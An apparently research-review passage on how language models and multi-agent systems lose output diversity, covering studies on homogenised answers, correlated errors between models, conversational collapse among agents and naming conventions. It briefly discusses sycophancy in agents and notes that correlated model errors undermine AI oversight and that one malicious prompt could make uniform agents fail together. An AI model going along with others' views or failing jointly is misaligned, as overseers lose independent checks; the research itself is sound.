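The Think model lost most of its variety by imitating the outputs of two other models. The Instruct model began as a copy of the Think model after that imitation stage, then imitated a broader set of sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter as well as the method. But they did not vary the number of sources while holding everything else fixed, so some of the recovery may come from retraining in general.

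When reward optimisation was the only later training stage, it reduced variety much less than one might expect from the simple theory. But the models trained this way were also much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think. In the Instruct model, reward optimisation removed 37% of the original variety on the same problems.

### More variety lost than accuracy required

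A model that gets better at a task necessarily loses some variety because it makes fewer mistakes. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) separated this necessary loss from any further loss by using board games, where a solver can list the best moves. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants. One variant has a 15-cell board. Another uses the 12 corners of two joined cubes, and players win by holding the four corners of a rectangle. The third uses a five-by-five grid, and the first player to occupy four cells that form a square wins. The solver looked only four moves ahead on this grid, so its best moves there are approximate.

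For each game, the researchers made four training sets from the same positions, with the same number of examples. Two sets showed one best move per position, and two showed every best move. For a position with three best moves, the one-move sets repeated the solver's first choice three times, while the others gave each move once. One set of each kind also included written reasoning before the move.

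They then tested each model on 200 positions per game, half of them new, and drew eight moves for each position. They measured variety as entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always plays the same move and 1.58 bits if it plays three moves equally often. For a position with n legal moves, of which k are best, a model that plays a best move with probability p can have an entropy of at most

h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

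where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Take a position with six legal moves, three of them best. Playing at random gives p = 0.5 and an entropy of 2.58 bits. At p = 0.9 the maximum is 2.05 bits, and a perfect player can still have 1.58. Perfection therefore costs only 1 bit of variety here, and a perfect player that always makes the same move has given up another 1.58 for nothing.

Training on one move per position made the models more accurate but reduced their variety to well below this ceiling. Most of the drop came in the first few passes through the data, before the models were very accurate. With written reasoning, models trained on one move were accurate on familiar positions but had almost no variety left. Models trained on all the best moves, also with reasoning, were about as accurate on familiar positions and clearly more varied, and they remained more varied on new positions.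 Without reasoning, models trained on all the best moves also kept variety but were often less accurate.

Reasoning also narrowed play, reducing entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, both versions already played almost the same move every time. Yet reasoning substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Sha and colleagues suggest that writing out reasons strengthens a model's slight initial leaning towards one move. The same patterns appeared when the models played full games against four simple programs, including one that moved at random and one that searched ahead for the best move.

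Always showing the solver's first choice probably demonstrates less varied moves than several human teachers would. Estimating entropy from eight samples also tends to understate it, which may exaggerate the distance to the ceiling. Neither point explains away the difference between the two kinds of training, which were measured in the same way.

### Why temperature changes words more readily than plans

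Operators can try to restore variety by raising the sampling temperature, T. Sampling at temperature T replaces each next-word probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T), so a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. But most words in an answer affect only its phrasing, while a few, often near the beginning, set the plan that later words follow. The added randomness therefore mostly changes the phrasing, especially after training has made one plan much more likely than the others.

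Suppose the usual plan has a probability of 0.98 and another good plan has 0.02 at the word that decides between them. A temperature of 2 raises the second plan's probability to 0.125, but the same temperature applies to every other word. If 1,000 senseless words share a total probability of 0.0001 at some step, a temperature of 2 raises that total to 0.24. A temperature high enough to change the plan can therefore ruin the text that carries it out, unless the decoding rule discards unlikely words.

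Experiments mostly fit this account. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), vocabulary was at least as varied at a temperature of 1 as at 0 in every case but one. Temperature had less effect on the variety of ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the text was often garbled. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), in which the models also conversed with one another, found that intermediate temperatures generally produced the most movement in meaning.

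The effect of temperature differs greatly between models. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models answered each cue 100 times with the first word that came to mind. At a temperature of 2, a Mistral model averaged 33.8 different answers per cue, close to the human figure of 38.4, while a larger Qwen model averaged 2.6. Raising the temperature can also add variety in meaning. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it did so even when a model was already thinking in several languages. Changing the language at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as using only English at 2.0.

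### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how similar answers are when one model is sampled repeatedly and when different models answer the same question. If only repeated sampling produced similar answers, an operator could avoid the problem by using several models. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, such as requests for slogans or stories, and chose 100 of them. More than 70 models each answered every question 50 times. The researchers measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

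When a single model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output might be responsible, but they did not test this.

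Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the comparison with randomly paired answers makes the effect look larger than it is. Answers to different questions share no topic, while any two answers to the same question will have words and format in common. Their stricter baseline pairs answers to the same question that express different ideas, drawn from 43 of the original models. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61% above 0.8 in one of their tests, which is two to three times the stricter baseline, so an effect remains.

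Counting ideas directly avoids much of this difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. The newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their answers, and the older models did so in 90.2% of their answers to a nearly identical request. These percentages are not typical, because answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects tested. They also don't prove that models' answers are less varied than people's, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and neither team measured how varied their answers would be.

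The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a rule that drops words much less likely than the top one, at a temperature of 2.0. The answers stayed similar, which they took as one reason to address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings had never shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is little evidence against other measures. In their own test, rewording the request cut the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 0.48 to about 0.35, but it did not clearly increase the number of ideas.

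### Agreement on wrong answers

Agreement is desirable when a question has one right answer. Raw agreement rates are therefore a poor sign of a problem, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will both be right on 81% of questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they chose at random among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance. Once the researchers allowed for accuracy, having the same developer added only about two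 to seven percentage points, so most of the agreement had other sources.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions but subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that chance would be, given the models' accuracies, if they answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from their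 accuracy.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. κ rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the account of narrowing in the later stages of training but does not prove it.

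Both chance baselines assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, but well-written tests include wrong options that attract almost anyone. Models can also agree because they share guessing habits. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, although this pattern depended heavily on one very small model. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern stayed with the letters.

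### Newer models and stricter baselines

Some wrong options are chosen more often than others, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the other models' errors on each question to estimate how often two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer by chance. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, average agreement on wrong answers was still above chance, at about 0.14 on a scale like κ.

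They also tested whether models that resemble one another on open-ended questions, as in *Artificial Hivemind*, tend to fail together. Excess agreement was about the same for the pairs most similar in meaning (0.141) as for the least similar (0.139). A measure based on how well a compression program could shorten two models' texts together was a better predictor. After a correction for the characters used, excess agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. An operator who picks models because their essays differ in meaning may therefore gain no protection against shared mistakes.

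The link with capability also appears in recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. At 92% accuracy, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Reward optimisation alone does not seem to produce this overlap, because it slightly reduced the correlation when applied to three small models.

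Wrong reference answers could account for part of this. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and the judges made independent mistakes on 5% of the items, their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.33. This problem affects very accurate models most, since they have few real errors to dilute the false ones.

Estimation tasks show a similar overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' average errors on the same items was about 0.65, measured with methods that limit the influence of extreme items. Here the researchers did check the answer key, and removing the doubtful items changed the models' average error by only about 5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a mean correlation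 of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but it comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

In the estimation study, the errors of a model's copies were almost uncorrelated once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each item. Averaging fifty copies would remove most of the random scatter but leave the average error they share. If a model tends to guess ten times too high, so will the group. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting can even reduce accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, a majority vote over 16 answers was less accurate than one answer from the same model.

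### Agreement on methods

Agents can also all reach the right answer by the same method, which leaves them without an alternative if that method fails. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only, to find out how much of the lost variety was among them. If training had only removed mistakes, the correct answers should have stayed as varied as before.

The result depended on the task. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained among correct answers, so training had mainly removed errors. The share was 38% on a second programming benchmark, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on writing to fixed instructions. Lee and colleagues showed that embeddings can miss a change of method in mathematics, so the mathematics figures are less certain than they look.

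Even on HumanEval, the less accurate model was the better one to copy. Think solved 87.7% of the problems with a single attempt and Instruct 81.2%, but with 16 attempts each, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. The difference at 16 attempts is about four of the benchmark's 164 problems, and it matters only if the operator can test the attempts.

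## Does interaction make AI agents more alike?

Copies of one model often give similar answers before they interact, so agreement at the end of a discussion does not show that the discussion caused it. To measure the effect of interaction, researchers have to compare the answers agents give after a discussion with the answers the same agents give when working alone.

"More alike" can also mean several things. Members of one team may come to agree, separate teams may produce similar results without contact, or a single conversation may stop moving to new subjects. If the firm with the broken price method runs ten teams of five in the hope of ten different fixes, similarity between teams is the main danger. If it keeps one team working for a month, the bigger danger is that the conversation stalls. Two large studies from 2026 attribute lost variety to different causes, and they measured different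 things.

### Research proposals from different kinds of team

Chen and colleagues had teams of agents discuss 20 machine-learning topics and write one research proposal per discussion. Each kind of team held 50 separate discussions per topic and so produced 1,000 proposals, for a total of over 10,000. In the main experiments every agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and only the agents' roles and the rules of discussion differed. The Vendi score was calculated on the finished proposals, so it measures how much the work of separate teams differs, not whether the members of one team came to agree.

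The headline scores pool the proposals from all 20 topics. The appendices also include scores calculated within each topic and then averaged, and the teams rank differently on those.

| Team | Pooled Vendi score | Average score within a topic | Judged quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students as peers | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
| Senior leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
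| Mix of senior, mid-career and junior | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 3.09 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

A pooled score rises when proposals on different topics differ. If a team wrote one proposal for each of 20 unrelated topics and repeated each proposal 50 times, its pooled score would be 20, but its score within each topic would be 1. An operator who needs several approaches to one problem should look at the score within a topic.

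The junior peers beat the interdisciplinary experts on both measures, but their lead shrinks from 74% to 25%. The expert teams seem to have reused one template across topics. Their titles often repeated words such as "multi-scale", "modeling" and "clinical", and contained 729 different words out of 10,411, while the juniors' titles contained 958 out of 6,146. Within topics, the most varied proposals came from senior researchers without separate roles. That result is less certain than the others, because Chen and colleagues give this group a score of 3.09 in two experiments, while another of their tables implies 1.66.

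Chen and colleagues blame authority for the low scores, and one of their controlled tests supports this. They compared teams that had a leader with leaderless teams of seniors at three sampling temperatures. The leaderless teams scored 0.60 to 0.81 higher within topics at every temperature. Team structure accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, and temperature for 14%. Seniority alone does not seem to be the problem, since seniors scored slightly higher than juniors when all the agents were peers (3.02 against 2.89).

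The transcripts only partly support this account. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on", and they openly disagreed in fewer than 1%. Their turns also stayed closer to the leader's opening than the juniors' turns did to the first speaker's, with average similarities of 0.63 and 0.44. But the word counts imply about two collaborator turns per session in teams with a leader and about five turns in junior teams, and a longer discussion has more time to move away from its starting point. Per turn, collaborators added about as much new meaning as juniors did.

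DeepSeek-V3 both generated the proposals and rated their quality. It rated the interdisciplinary experts' proposals as more novel than the juniors' (8.02 against 6.48) and the juniors' as more workable (7.95 against 6.42). Evidently, a proposal can seem novel on its own and still closely resemble the other 49.

### Bigger teams, private drafts and subgroups

Chen and colleagues found that the average diversity score within a topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32 as teams grew from three agents to seven. Diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 because they calculated it by dividing that score by the number of agents in a team. It would have fallen to 0.44 even if the score had not changed. The number of agents is not a natural ceiling either, because the score describes 50 proposals and could in principle reach 50 for a team of any size. The result does show poor returns, since more than doubling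 the size of the team made its proposals only 7% more diverse.

In the nominal group technique, developed for human committees, members write down their ideas before they see anyone else's. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, discussions that began this way started with more variety than ordinary ones, but the finished proposals were not reliably more varied. One test held the model and the roles fixed and compared the technique with "recursive" discussion, in which every agent sees the whole history from the start. Among agents playing senior researchers, writing alone first lowered the diversity score within a topic from 3.13 to 2.67, with a drop on all 20 topics. Among those playing juniors, it made no clear difference.

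With GPT-5.1, the technique scored 2.53, well above ordinary discussion at 1.66 but below recursive discussion at 2.82. These results do not support a general rule that agents produce more varied output when they see less of one another's work. Each team had to merge its ideas into one proposal, and teams with varied drafts may still settle on the same obvious theme when merging them.

Splitting agents into subgroups keeps information from some of them for longer. In one setup, a program shuffled the agents into new subgroups every round, and each agent saw only the messages from its own subgroups. A leader then read the last few rounds and wrote the proposal. Variety recovered midway through these discussions, and according to a model that rated the messages, criticism was highest there in the later rounds. But subgroups reduced variety when the agents ran on o1-mini, though that comparison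 did not fully control for the agents' roles.

Chen and colleagues also built teams from three different models, which raised the interdisciplinary teams' score within a topic from 2.20 to 2.94. Mixed-model teams of junior peers showed no gain in a test on five topics but a clear gain, from 2.76 to 3.40, in a test on all 20.

### Conversations with no topic

Kong, Lai and colleagues studied much longer conversations in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. The researchers told three copies of a model that they were in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever they wanted. The copies took turns in random order and could read recent messages and search a memory of older ones. They received no other outside input during the conversation. The researchers ran this setup three times for each of five models, with 1,000 rounds per run.

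They turned each block of ten rounds into one embedding and compared embeddings by cosine distance, which is 0 for texts that point in the same direction of meaning. If e₁ is the embedding of the first block and eₜ that of block t, the measures are:

- Variety within a run, 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁), is the distance from where the conversation began.
- Movement, 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁), is the distance from the previous block.
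- Variety across runs is the average distance between separate conversations at the same point in time.

The average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.19. The agents moved away from their starting point early on, then mostly stopped getting farther from it. "Collapse" is a strong word for this, because a conversation that levels off at 0.19 has not returned to its start or shrunk to a single idea. The agents could still be moving between ideas that are all about equally far from the start.

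Other measures do show some narrowing. The Vendi score of equal-sized samples of text, divided by the number of items in a sample, fell slightly, from 0.716 in the first third of the conversations to 0.696 in the last third. A separate method, which infers topics from word counts without embeddings, found a larger drop. The effective number of topics in a ten-round block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. New words kept appearing throughout, so an operator who tracked only vocabulary would have missed the narrowing.

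Kong and colleagues also compared the agents with people on Reddit. They gave teams of three agents six questions that people had discussed there, and cut every discussion, human or AI, to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The human discussions moved farther from their starting point (0.51 versus 0.37), and their Vendi score was more than twice the agents'. The gap narrowed but remained when the researchers adjusted for the human discussions having more participants.

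People are probably more varied than copies of one model, but we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of interaction. In a larger sample of 2,000 threads, the second human comment was 0.69 from the first, while the agents' second message was 0.28 from their first. By message 92, the distances were 0.75 and 0.46. The gap existed almost from the start and shrank as the conversations went on. Many Reddit users also answer the original question without reading the other replies, which keeps their answers more independent than those of agents in a shared conversation.

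### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of change, mostly in 200-round conversations with three runs per model. None reliably produced broader conversations that still made sense.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature between 0 and 2 | No reliable gain; at 2, the text often broke down |
| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | No gain within runs; runs more alike in three of four models |
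| No long-term memory | No gain within runs; runs more alike |
| A more varied choice of memories | No gain within runs; runs more alike in two of four models |
| New prompts, including personas and orders not to repeat | No reliable gain; some prompts reduced variety |
| Word choice that avoids recent content | No gain within runs; runs more alike |
| Three different models in one conversation | No gain within runs; runs somewhat more alike |
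| Models with fewer safety restrictions | No reliable gain |
| Steering against agreement | No reliable gain |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards variety | Runs less alike, but the text became nonsense |
| One, five or ten agents instead of three | No reliable gain |
| Two other software frameworks for running agents | No reliable gain |
| Unrelated text added every 30 rounds | Brief jumps, then a return to low variety |

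Raising the temperature can enlarge a model's vocabulary while reducing its variety in meaning. When the temperature rose from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, grew to about 36 times its size. Its variety in meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02 within runs and from 0.45 to 0.02 across runs. Random fragments contain many rare words, but an embedding model places long stretches of them close together.

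Reinforcement learning exposed the opposite weakness in the measures, because a reward for distance does not distinguish new ideas from broken text. Kong and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for moving away from recent messages, from its own opening and from the other agents. The runs became more different from one another because each ended up repeating its own kind of gibberish. Within a run, the model moved away from its opening immediately and then made no clear further progress.

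Researchers can steer a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it runs. Here they used a pattern that weakens sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others think. The steering cut the model's measured preference for agreeable answers by 58%, yet the conversations levelled off as before. The steering was imprecise, though. When the researchers asked the steered model whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, it began with "No" and then explained that the statement was a fact.

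Some of the changes may have worked even though none showed a reliable gain, because experiments with three runs per condition could miss quite large effects. One of the other frameworks raised Phi-4's variety within runs by an estimated 0.20, which would more than double it, but the uncertainty was too great to rule out chance. The findings that runs became more alike are also less certain than they look. Three runs form three pairs, and every run belongs to two of them, so the pairs are not independent. The researchers estimated the typical standard error of a three-run estimate at 0.066, which is not much smaller than the drop of 0.086 for mixed models.

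### Structure or self-repetition?

Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity collapses mainly because of how agents interact, not because of any weakness in the model. Kong and colleagues found that a single agent fed only its own earlier output moved away from its starting point and then slowed down, just as a team of three did. Interaction therefore cannot be necessary for agents to slow down in this way.

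The experiments differ so much that both observations can be true.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a research proposal on a set topic | None |
| Typical length | About five rounds | 200 to 1,000 rounds |
| Main comparison | Finished proposals from separate teams | Later and earlier parts of a conversation |
| Baseline | Another kind of discussion | The standard three-agent conversation |
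| Repetition | 50 sessions on each of 20 topics | Usually three runs per model |

The most important difference between the two sets of experiments is the length of the discussions. A whole discussion in Chen and colleagues' experiments would fit within the first ten-round block of Kong and colleagues', which serves as the baseline for later rounds. Chen and colleagues therefore could not have seen a conversation level off after dozens of rounds, and Kong and colleagues' main measure does not capture what happens in the first five rounds.

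The two teams broadly agree on the one question they both studied, which is how a single conversation changes over time. Chen and colleagues found that the group moved less between rounds as the conversation went on, while its ideas spread out around a settled direction. Kong and colleagues also saw movement slow after an early expansion. Neither team saw agents converge steadily on one idea from the first message.

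The measures also define variety differently. Kong and colleagues gave some agents brainstorming roles, with one proposing research ideas, another criticising them and a third keeping alternatives under consideration. Variety within runs fell in two of the four models. But a team that keeps to its task will stay close in meaning to its opening, even if it proposes 40 different experiments. Chen and colleagues' within-topic score would count those experiments as variety if they appeared in different proposals.

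Kong and colleagues have some evidence for how self-repetition works. They replayed conversations through Llama 3, a model whose internal activity they could inspect, and looked at its induction heads, components that find earlier occurrences of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. In 759 cases where a word had usually been followed by the same word, the model ranked that word first 61% of the time. A conversation's own history also helped compress its later stretches, more than another run's history or the same history in shuffled order did. Agents therefore do seem to be drawn toward repeating what is in their history, regardless of who wrote it.

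Another piece of their evidence is weaker. Only 17% of the words that were rare early in a conversation were still in use at the end, compared with 92% of the common ones, but some of that gap would arise by chance. A word that makes up one in every 10,000 words would appear in a given stretch of 1,000 words only about 10% of the time, even if its rate of use had not changed.

These differences explain most of the conflict, but Chen and colleagues' conclusion is still too strong. They show that one arrangement can produce more varied proposals than another with the same model. To show that discussion itself destroys variety, they would also need to test agents that had the same roles but wrote their proposals alone. Their results also depend heavily on the model. Interdisciplinary teams on GPT-5.1 scored 1.66 within a topic. The appendices give two different scores for the same kind of team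 on DeepSeek-V3, 2.20 and 3.09, so the gap between the models is either 0.54 or 1.43. Teams of junior peers showed almost no gap. Because the effect of a team's structure depends on the model, an operator cannot assume that an arrangement that worked with one model will work with another.

### Reading each other's solutions

*The Interaction Tax* covers 11 problems on which a program can score any solution, unlike written proposals, which have no answer key. It can therefore show whether interaction makes the results worse as well as more similar. The researchers used Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models, gave every set-up the same budget, and measured how much interaction added to the score compared with independent attempts. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

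A loop of solving, reviewing and refining raised the average score by 0.044 when all the agents were copies of one model, but lowered it by 0.035 when they ran on different models. Debate raised the score by 0.012 with copies and lowered it by 0.078 with different models. The researchers conclude that agents that read one another's full solutions lose the differences that made mixing models worthwhile, and they call this loss the interaction tax.

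One problem, a task named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, has a large influence on these averages. GPT-4o gave the same simple answer to it every time, and that answer happened to score best. Without this task, the review loop changes the average by +0.003 with copies and +0.001 with different models, so the tax disappears. The tax remains for debate, which changes the average by −0.007 with copies and −0.109 with different models, but most of it comes from one other problem.

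There is also little sign that debate made solutions more alike. The average distance between solutions was 0.315 for different models working alone and 0.312 after debate. It fell to 0.229 only when one agent read three independent proposals and wrote the final answer. On five of seven tasks, that agent copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time. Copying is sensible when the operator needs one answer and the scores are trustworthy, but it becomes harmful if the whole team then continues from the copied solution.

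In the best-known result from this work, the first exchange made solutions worse in 17 of 30 runs (57%) on two mathematical problems. The same Gemini model played the solver, the reviewer and the refiner, so there were no differences between models to lose, and the interaction tax cannot explain the result. A likelier cause is that the reviewer gave vague advice and the refiner made a decent solution worse by following it.

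Criticism helped a lot when solutions had to obey a strict rule. In the knapsack task, an agent picks the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The agents reached a valid solution in none of 15 runs when they kept the best of eight independent attempts, and in 7 of 15 (47%) with the review loop. The success rate rose from 0% to 73% in another task, where the agent picks as many numbers from 1 to 100 as it can without including three that are evenly spaced, such as 3, 7 and 11. The conference abstract of *The Interaction Tax* reports the two results together as a rise from 0% to 47–73% and names only the knapsack as an example, so both figures can look like knapsack results.

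Mixing models had opposite effects on these two tasks. In debates about the knapsack, teams of different models found valid solutions in ten of ten runs, and teams of copies did so in two. On the evenly spaced numbers, teams of different models succeeded in none of ten runs, and teams of copies succeeded in six. The researchers suggest that criticism works when a fault is easy to find, such as an overweight bag. This explains only part of the pattern, because the review loop with copies did better on the task where faults are harder to find. Two tasks with ten runs each are too few for a firm conclusion.

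### How a population settles on a convention

Some agreement is useful. The firm's agents need one name for each shop, and it hardly matters which. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied such choices with a naming game. In each round, paired agents each picked a name from a list and were rewarded if the names matched or penalised if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know it belonged to a larger population. The populations still settled on shared names, and they often favoured particular ones even when agents tested individually showed no preference.

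A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose new agents choose names A and B equally often and keep their name after a match. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches with probability 0.2, and one that said B switches with probability 0.4. If x is the share of agents using A, the share rises on average by

0.4x(1 − x) − 0.2x(1 − x) = 0.2x(1 − x)

in each round. In a large population it goes from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, and A almost always wins. A test of new agents would find no bias, because the bias lies in how they react to disagreement.

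Luck plays a larger part with only two agents. Both start with A a quarter of the time, both start with B a quarter of the time, and they disagree the other half. When they disagree, the next change that makes them agree leads to A with probability 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 0.73. Overall, A wins about 61% of the time. The same agents therefore look much less biased in a pair than in a large group, where they almost always settle on A.

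In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied real models in groups of different sizes and found that interaction could amplify a model's existing preference, override it or create a new one. The effect of group size differed between models and did not simply rise or fall as groups grew. Above a critical size, the outcomes followed a deterministic mathematical model, so chance no longer decided them. Testing five agents may therefore be a poor guide to how five hundred will behave.

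These games reward agreement, so convergence counts as success. They are relevant to exploration when agents adopt a search method the same way they adopt a name, because others use it.

### Why an agent changes its answer

An agent may change its answer after a discussion for several reasons. It may have conformed, adopting an answer because other agents gave it. A good argument or evidence may have persuaded it. It may have revised its answer simply because it looked at the problem again. Or the change may be chance, because a model that samples its words can give a different answer each time.

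An experiment can separate these causes by showing different things to copies of the same agent. The numbers below are invented.

| What the agent sees before it answers again | Answers that change, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The question alone, in a fresh session | 12 |
| Its own earlier answer | 20 |
| Its own answer and the others' answers | 45 |
| All of these and the others' reasons | 55 |

In this example, about 12 changes are due to chance, 8 to a second look, 25 to the others' answers and 10 to their reasons. The split is approximate because the causes can interact. A long argument may also persuade agents by sounding confident, so a researcher should include some bad arguments and check that they persuade fewer agents than good ones do.

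AI agents can change many of their answers by chance without becoming more alike. If they all draw new answers independently from the same probabilities as before, their expected agreement stays the same. But if every copy tends to correct its first answer in the same direction when it reconsiders, agreement will rise even though no agent has seen another's work. A researcher who compares answers only before and after a discussion could mistake this rise for social influence.

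Few of the experiments above separate the causes this well. Kong and colleagues' single-agent experiment shows that a model can converge under the influence of its own earlier output. Their steering test suggests that a tendency to agree is not the main cause, at least in the one small model they steered. The polite openings in Chen and colleagues' transcripts look like conformity, but an agent that begins with "Building on" might have made the same point without seeing the other agents' messages.

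The tasks with strict rules in *The Interaction Tax* show the clearest difference between self-revision and review by separate roles. When a Gemini model criticised and revised its own solution, the result was valid in 13% of knapsack runs and 7% of runs with the evenly spaced numbers. With separate solver, reviewer and refiner roles, the same model reached 47% and 73%. Self-revision alone therefore explains little of the gain. The reviewer's specific criticisms probably explain more, though the two set-ups also differed in their prompts and number of rounds.

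An agent is sometimes right to conform. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two of them disagree with the third. If all three make independent errors, the odds in favour of the two are 1.5²/1.5, or 1.5, so they are right with probability 0.6 and the third agent should switch. If the two always make the same errors, their answers count as one. The odds are then 1.5/1.5, or 1, and the third agent has no reason to prefer their answer to its own. Copies of one model fall somewhere between these cases, so an agent that treats each copy's answer as independent evidence will give up its own answer too easily.

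## Do uniform populations of AI agents fail in unfamiliar conditions?

Agents that make the same mistakes on ordinary test questions may also fail together when conditions change, but not necessarily. The Gradient Institute report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls such joint failure "monoculture collapse". If all the agents run on the same model, one malicious prompt or one new kind of situation could make them all fail at once, and an operator might take their agreement as a sign that nothing is wrong. Gradient Institute later wrote that this was largely a theoretical concern when the report came out in mid-2025.

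### How to test the claim

To test this, a researcher would need populations that perform equally well in familiar conditions and differ only in diversity, and would then measure how much each population's performance drops when conditions change. Without equal performance at the start, a mixed population might cope better only because it includes a stronger model.

Suppose agents of types X and Y each complete 80% of their tasks. Then conditions change, and the X agents complete 70% while the Y agents complete 20%.

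| Population | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| All Y | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Half X, half Y, working separately | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Half X, half Y, with Y copying X's method | 80 | 70 | 10 |

When the agents work separately, the mixed population loses 35 points, the average of the two uniform populations' losses. Diversity spares the operator the larger loss of using only Y, but it reduces the average loss only if the agents that cope can help the others, or if only one agent needs to succeed. Comparing the mixed population only with all Y would make uniformity look harmful, even though all X loses less than the mixed population. A fair test therefore needs a uniform population of each type, and preferably several different changes in conditions.

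Most of the research on shared errors and lost variety does not measure what happens after conditions change, though its results make joint failure more plausible. Kohli tested nine judges and Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, both on ordinary benchmark questions. Chen and colleagues measured how varied research proposals were, but did not change the task halfway through.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

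An algorithmic monoculture is a field whose decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm. People often compare it to a region that plants a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without a comparable shock.

In the basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate tool, but the tool gives both firms the same ranking.

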